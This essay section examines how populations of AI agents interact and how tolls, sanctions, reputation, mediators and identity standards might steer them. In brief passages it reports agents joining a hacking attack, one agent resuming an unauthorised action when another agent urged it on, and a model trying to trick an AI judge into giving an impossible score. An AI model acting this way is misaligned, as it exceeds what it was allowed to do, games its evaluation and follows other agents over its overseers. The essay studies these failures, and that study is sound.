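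Adding agents also does not reliably make a group more capable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that collective intelligence may grow with the number of agents and how densely they interact. But in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, with most models, agents had more trouble agreeing as the group grew, and agents running the same strong model often crowded onto the same choice.

### What does "unmanaged" mean?

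Nearly all deployed agents have owners, who choose the model, write the instructions, pay for the computing and can switch the agent off. This is a serious objection to calling these agents a digital wilderness. Newport adds that the vast majority of highly capable AI systems are predictable and controllable, and that the trouble comes from one kind, language models that companies connect to powerful tools and run unsupervised for long periods.

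But "unmanaged" can describe two situations. An agent may have no operator, because its owner has abandoned it or lost control of it. None of the populations described so far from outside the laboratory clearly fits this. An agent without an operator would need to find computing power that somebody else pays for.

Much more commonly, every agent has an operator, but nobody is responsible for how the agents interact. Web crawlers, pricing programs at rival petrol stations and agents on Moltbook are unmanaged in this sense. Operators can correct their own agents, but they may not see the harm these interactions cause or have any reason to prevent it.

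It can also be hard to say who is to blame, which Tomašev and colleagues call the "problem of many hands". When 20 equally active crawlers send a site twice as many requests as it can answer, each accounts for only 5 per cent of the traffic. Any one operator could truthfully say that the site would still be overloaded without its crawler, because at least ten crawlers would have to stop before the site could answer every request.

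Agents with a single owner may also go unmanaged. OpenAI ran all the agents in the Hugging Face incident, but it thought it had isolated them from one another, so it was not managing how they interacted. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, doubts that people can keep track of more than about ten agents. That number is a guess, but nobody could have read 70,000 messages and files as the agents exchanged them.

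There is little systematic evidence about how such populations fail. *Agents of Chaos* reports this gap for agents that run continuously and deal with both people and other agents. It also reports that Moltbook had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks, though far fewer were active.

### Could safe agents be enough?

Baronchelli concludes that "safety is not automatically compositional", meaning that a system built from safe parts may not be safe. The Hugging Face incident can't establish this, because the agents involved were not safe to begin with. Baronchelli notes that, for the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' normal refusals to help with hacking. If all 700 agents that joined the attack had firmly refused, there would have been no attack.

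One agent recognised that an action was unauthorised and stopped, but resumed when another agent told it to continue. An agent is reliably safe only if it still refuses unsafe actions when other agents press it to take them, so a safety test would have to include that pressure.

Well-behaved models may also keep a population well behaved. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, with later agents able to inherit successful strategies. Claude populations kept cooperating at a rate of around 80 to 90 per cent. GPT-4 populations started at about 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60 per cent. Copying success therefore does not always reduce restraint the way it did in the harbour, because cooperation can be a successful strategy when agents respond to one another.

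These were old models, and each population used only one of them. Cooperative agents can do well until an aggressive one joins them, as Doves do until a Hawk arrives. Emergence World did mix models, but ten agents in one reported run are too little evidence to settle whether good conduct spreads or gives way to bad. Bariach and Law dispute that safer agents are enough, but even they accept that an environment with safer agents is more likely to be safe overall.

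Sceptics can also point out that people or prompts caused many of the patterns that attracted attention. Moltbook's own instructions suggested some of the phrases its agents used most, and GPT-4o attacked its neighbour much less often when the prompt mentioned a simulation game. The same objection applies to Hammond and colleagues' own experiments. The researchers report "unprompted" attacks by a Llama 2 model that was writing film reviews for an AI judge. In 4 per cent of cases, the model tried to trick the judge into giving a score of 1,000 on a scale of 0 to 10, but the researchers had first trained it on 120 documents that mentioned such tricks.

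This weakens the claim that harmful group behaviour arises by itself. But it is less reassuring about deployed agents, which also get prompts from people and learn from documents that describe attacks. A pattern that depends on one careless sentence can still do damage if thousands of agents receive that sentence.

Finally, most of the experiments used models that were weak or are now outdated, and stronger ones may behave differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. The two drivers, for example, could have agreed on a side. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they arise from the agents' goals, which more capable agents achieve more effectively.

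Results so far are mixed, even for coordination. Reasoning models did better than others in GovSim's fishery, but GPT-6 Luna caused a traffic jam even without a misleading warning. Weak models can make a population look safer than it would be with stronger ones. For example, if agents cannot break out of an isolated environment, researchers cannot observe what they would do together outside it.

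## What can steer a population that no one commands?

Safer agents can still overload a road or empty a lake together, so some remedies have to change how agents interact. Economists and regulators have tried several of these remedies on people, and researchers have begun to test them on AI agents.

### A toll on the crowded road

In *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, Roughgarden (2007) retells an example that the economist Arthur Pigou published in 1920. Two roads connect the same two towns. The long road always takes an hour, and the short road takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of drivers who use it.

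The short road is never slower than the long one, so every driver takes it and every trip lasts an hour. If half the drivers took each road, those on the long road would still need an hour, but the others would need only 30 minutes. The average trip would be 45 minutes, the lowest possible.

The price of anarchy is the average delay at equilibrium divided by the lowest possible average delay, in this case 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. Roughgarden shows that it can't exceed 4/3 in a road network of any size if delays rise in a straight line with traffic. If they rise with the fourth power of traffic, as planners often assume, the limit is about 2.15. In a standard model of queues on a computer network there is no limit, because delays grow without bound as traffic nears capacity.

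Each driver who joins the short road slightly delays everyone already on it, but ignores this when choosing a route. The total delay the driver causes is proportional to *x*. Suppose each driver must pay a toll for this delay, worth *x* hours of their time. The short road then takes *x* hours plus a toll worth another *x*, while the long road takes 1 hour with no toll, so drivers split evenly. In *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005) describe it as well known that such tolls remove the inefficiency.

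The drivers gain only if they get the money back. Those on the short road save half an hour but pay a toll worth half an hour. If the toll-setter shares the revenue equally among all the drivers, each receives the value of a quarter of an hour and is better off than before.

The toll-setter has to know how delays rise with traffic and how much drivers value their time. The table shows what happens if the estimate of the value of time is wrong. The fixed toll stays at the amount that would be right if the estimate were correct, and the variable toll rises and falls with *x*.

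| True value of drivers' time | Average trip, fixed toll | Average trip, variable toll |
|---|---|---|
| Half the estimate | 60 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Same as the estimate | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Twice the estimate | 49 minutes | 47 minutes |

In the first row, the fixed toll drives everyone off the short road, and the average trip is as long as with no toll. The variable toll works better, and the setter needs to watch only one road. In larger networks, even variable tolls can backfire if the setter doesn't know how drivers respond to them.

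A fee could also support the weighted coin flips that reduce overload. In the earlier example of three agents sharing one unit, an agent gained by requesting every round while the other two requested in only one round in three. A fee of two-thirds of a point per request would cancel that gain.

Tolls can correct agents' incentives, but they don't correct agents' mistakes. Ezaki and colleagues' agents stayed on a jammed road after a warning, even though switching would have saved a driver more than an hour. Agents that ignore such a large time saving may also ignore a toll. An agent will also respond to a toll only if its instructions give it a reason to avoid the cost.

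### Punishment by other agents

Members of a group can make selfishness less rewarding, without a central enforcer, by punishing one another. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven language-model agents this option in a public goods game of 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which grew by 60 per cent before the members shared it equally. Agents also chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token either to give another member a token or to take three away.

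If all seven agents are in the group with sanctions, one that keeps its 20 tokens ends up 15.4 tokens better off than if it had contributed them, because contributing would have returned only 20 × 1.6/7 ≈ 4.6. If each of the other six spends one token to punish it, it loses 18 tokens, more than it gained by free-riding. But each of the six would save a token by leaving the punishment to the others, so punishing is itself a social dilemma.

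The table compares four of the models with people who had played a similar game in 2006:

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

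The agents that contributed most hardly ever punished anyone. The threat of punishment may have made them cooperate, but they may equally have cooperated out of habit. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models trained to reason, such as o1-mini, mostly contributed less than the others. Those models are obsolete, and the difference may no longer hold. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that newer models, whether or not they were trained to reason, nearly always defect in one-round social dilemmas.

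Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a better test of punishment by comparing the same game with and without it. In groups of four people, the option to punish raises last-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. In groups of four Qwen 2.5 agents, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens, depending on model size. Models of three of the six sizes tended to punish the agents that had contributed most. These models are small and old. Teo's software also counted unreadable answers as decisions not to punish, so the true amount of punishment may have been higher.

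Sanctions may also be too weak. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the Emergence World town with ten Grok agents and let victims and witnesses report crimes from anywhere. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the typical gap between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions did not change the behaviour of the sanctioned agents.

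A simpler explanation seems to fit the paper's own figures. An offender gained about 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points even if every report was proven. Because that was less than the gain, a perfectly calculating agent would have carried on too. Anchor's role description also included an instruction to create conflict.

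The other nine agents committed 11 crimes when a signed record could prove any true report, compared with 28 when proof depended on witnesses. The prompt may have caused this difference, because agents in the first case read that a reported crime is always proven. Reporting was risky, since offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

### Eight ways to run a market

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared punishment with other remedies in a simulated market. Each of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents produced one good and needed two others. Agents could talk freely, and a trader could take another's goods without delivering its own. After 50 rounds, Ng and Shen started adding programmed traders that always cheated, and by the last 50 rounds these made up 47 per cent of the market. The table shows how much an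 average honest agent gained:

| Arrangement | First 50 rounds, no programmed cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut links to cheats | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends | 318 | 1,288 |
| Talking only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court that hears complaints | 206 | 852 |
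| Punishment by other agents | 189 | 685 |

Ng and Shen think the market with punishment came last because each agent left the punishing to others. That can't be the full explanation, because a market where nobody punishes anyone should do as well as one with talking only. The market with punishment was already 41 per cent behind before the first programmed cheat arrived, so the honest agents may have been punishing one another.

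Each arrangement was run only once, so their ranking is uncertain. When Ng and Shen replaced the programmed cheats with saboteurs controlled by a language model, honest agents gained 14 per cent more under one version of the saboteurs' instructions and 13 per cent less under another. The top two arrangements differ by about as much.

### Partners who meet again, and partners who don't

A bad reputation can act as a punishment without anyone having to sacrifice anything to impose it. Tewolde and colleagues compared reputation with three other mechanisms, using six models in four social dilemmas. They scaled payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. They also simulated what happens when users keep switching to the models that earn more.

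| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner every round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their own records | 0.32 | not tested |
| New partners, with their past partners' records too | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repeated play with the same partner can sustain cooperation because defecting now can reduce an agent's later payoffs. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each per round, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3. Each round has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. An agent that always cooperates with a cooperative partner can expect a total of 10. If it defects in the first round and both defect from then on, it gets 3 and then 1 in each of an average of four more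 rounds, for an expected total of 7.

In theory, records of past behaviour should do the same for agents that keep changing partners. In practice, agents usually defected against partners that had just defected, but a good record brought little benefit, because agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with those that had no record yet.

The last column also bears on whether selection pressure makes populations more selfish. In Willis and colleagues' simulations, users who copied success mostly ended up with selfish agents, but here copying success led to almost full cooperation because the mechanisms had made cooperation more profitable.

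Reputation works only if agents can't easily change their names, since a cheat could otherwise return under a new name and leave its record behind. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents new labels in every round, so the agents could punish a low contribution immediately but couldn't track repeat offenders across rounds. On Moltbook, one person could control dozens of agents, so a bad reputation would be easy to escape if it were attached only to the agent and not to the person controlling it.

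Punishment is weaker in large groups because each member gains less from it. Suppose that one agent alone pays to punish a free-rider in the game with seven agents, and that the free-rider then contributes all its tokens in every later round. The punisher spends six tokens and gets back 32/7 ≈ 4.6 a round, so it recovers the cost in two rounds. In a group of 64, it would spend seven tokens and get back half a token a round, so recovering the cost would take 14 rounds. It would also have to monitor 63 other agents.

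### Fewer links, and pauses

One way to steer such a population is to keep groups small. In Willis and colleagues' simulations, groups of four preserved their shared stock far better than groups of 64. But a website can't split its visitors into groups of four without giving each group its own share of the capacity.

Another way to steer a population is to let agents choose whom they deal with. Cutting links to cheats came second in Ng and Shen's market. They also cite an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which a system that combined reputations with cutting links raised cooperation in a public goods game from 19 to 85 per cent. But in Passaro and colleagues' naming games, a committed minority could overturn most models' conventions more easily when agents met only a few neighbours.

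Removing a connection can help even when nobody cheats. In an example that Dietrich Braess published in 1968, drivers have two routes. Each consists of one road that always takes an hour and one that takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of drivers on it. Drivers split evenly, and every trip takes an hour and a half. If someone then builds an instant link between the routes, drivers can use both of the *x* roads and avoid the one-hour roads. For each driver this is never worse than the old routes, so everybody does it. Both *x* roads fill up and every trip takes two hours, so closing the link would save everyone half an hour.

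Markets use temporary closures, known as circuit breakers. American exchanges normally stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, stop it again at 13 per cent and close for the day at 20 per cent. A pause interrupts the feedback between trading programs and gives people time to step in. In the Flash Crash, buyers returned during a pause of only five seconds.

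A badly designed pause in trading can make a market fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading when the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day at 7 per cent. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then dropped the rule. A common explanation is that investors hurried to sell while they still could.

An online service could pause in the same way when requests from agents surge. But the pause would achieve little if all the agents tried again the moment it ended, as copies of one model might.

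### Mixing models

Using different models helps when agents need to make different choices, as Ballestero and colleagues found with agents that named cities. Variety may also make it harder for pricing programs to keep prices high together.

Variety does harm when agents need to make the same choice. For example, the two copies of GPT-3.5 with different traffic rules usually blocked the ambulance. A mixed population can also include a model that makes the outcome worse for the others, as GPT-4o-mini did in some of GovSim's fisheries.

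In Emergence World, more agents survived in the town that mixed models than in the worst single-model towns, but fewer than in the best. Mixing models worked rather like spreading an investment, though with one reported run per town, this is only an illustration.

It is also unclear who would create the variety. Even if all its competitors have picked the strongest agent, a company has little reason to pick a weaker one, except in situations like the minority game, which reward being different.

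### Names, records and designed markets

Tolls, punishments and reputations depend on knowing which agent did what and who is responsible for that agent. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar argues that there is still no reliable way to confirm who is behind an agent's purchase. Shikiar runs the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for proving identity, so he has an interest in that conclusion.

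Official work on this has begun. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It includes research on identity for "multi-agent interactions" (NIST, 2026), so it covers more than the behaviour of single models. NIST says it aims to foster industry-led standards that let agents work with one another and with other digital systems. The initiative is a programme of research and standards and does not bind anyone. In October, NIST added Booth and colleagues' *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series on agents' identities and permissions.

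The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on the same problem. Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) reports that the problem came up repeatedly at the organisation's San Francisco meeting, where one session dealt with tracing how agents delegate and interact. Flanagan also asks how identifying agents affects the people they act for. A system that links every request to a person makes agents accountable, but it also records in detail what that person does.

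Records don't change behaviour unless somebody uses them. In one study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, agents in a town signed every action, but nothing enforced the rules. The town averaged 8.7 crimes per run, compared with 12.3 without signatures. This difference is small given that runs without signatures ranged from 0 to 33 crimes.

A more ambitious idea is to design the whole market in which agents meet. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), also led by Tomašev, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Its "permeability" is how much events inside it can affect the human economy, and vice versa. A completely sealed market would be useless to people, but in a very open one, a crash among agents could quickly spread to the human economy. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so the paper argues for putting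 safeguards in place beforehand. For instance, a cap on the money agents can move out of the market would contain losses but also block some useful trade.

The mediators tested by Tewolde and colleagues and by Ng and Shen are small pieces of such a market. Agents propose and vote on rules for the mediator, and each agent can then let the mediator decide for it or act for itself. In Ng and Shen's market, neither trader could cheat if both handed the trade over to the mediator. The service was free, so an honest trader had no reason to refuse it.

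Even a sound arrangement can fail if it takes too much effort to use. Contracts did best in Tewolde and colleagues' games, but in Ng and Shen's market they did worse than talk without contracts. Each contract in that market took several steps to propose, sign and carry out, and traders broke 21 per cent of those that came due. The number of trades fell from 12,563 to 2,717.

### Does this bring back a central authority?

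Somebody has to collect a toll, run a mediator and issue identities, so one could object that these remedies work only by restoring the authority the population was supposed to do without.

This is partly true, but a toll-setter has much less power than a commander, because tolls change what each road costs and still leave every driver to choose. The greater danger is that whoever makes or applies the rules will abuse them. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) illustrates this danger with a public goods game in which one leader can fine all the other members but never pays a fine.

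An institution that punishes the wrong members can reduce cooperation below its level with no institution. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) describes a model in which some members give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors. Cooperation rose when an institution also punished the defectors. When the institution punished those members instead, cooperation fell almost to zero, lower than with no institution.

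Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what happens when the authority cheats. They divided their ten agents among three organisations, one of which ran the town's computer system, blocked crimes and judged reports. While it was honest, there were no crimes. The researchers then programmed this organisation to let its agents commit crimes, delete the evidence and file false reports. Its agents committed 71 crimes in five runs. It upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and all 55 of its false reports. The agents could have proposed removing a member of the cheating organisation, but none did.

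In a second version, each organisation kept its own copy of a signed record, and an action took effect only if both of the other organisations' systems accepted it. The same tricks then led to no crimes and no false convictions. The researchers, who had developed the record system themselves, acknowledge that this result follows almost directly from the design. The agents also had no way to attack the record system. Still, the result shows that agents can have enforceable rules without trusting a single enforcer. However, requiring everyone's approval would let any one organisation block the others' legitimate actions.

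Agents left to themselves may ask for an authority. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed and wrote their own rules in 30 runs. No group proposed that members punish one another at a loss to themselves. When groups wanted penalties, they left them to an overseer or the simulation itself.

Repeated interaction with the same partner requires the least authority, and it brought Tewolde and colleagues' agents more than halfway to full cooperation. Human communities have gone further. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described fishing grounds, pastures and irrigation systems whose users made their own rules and enforced them for generations. Those users generally knew who belonged to the group and expected to meet again, which is rarely true of AI agents that different owners send to the same website.
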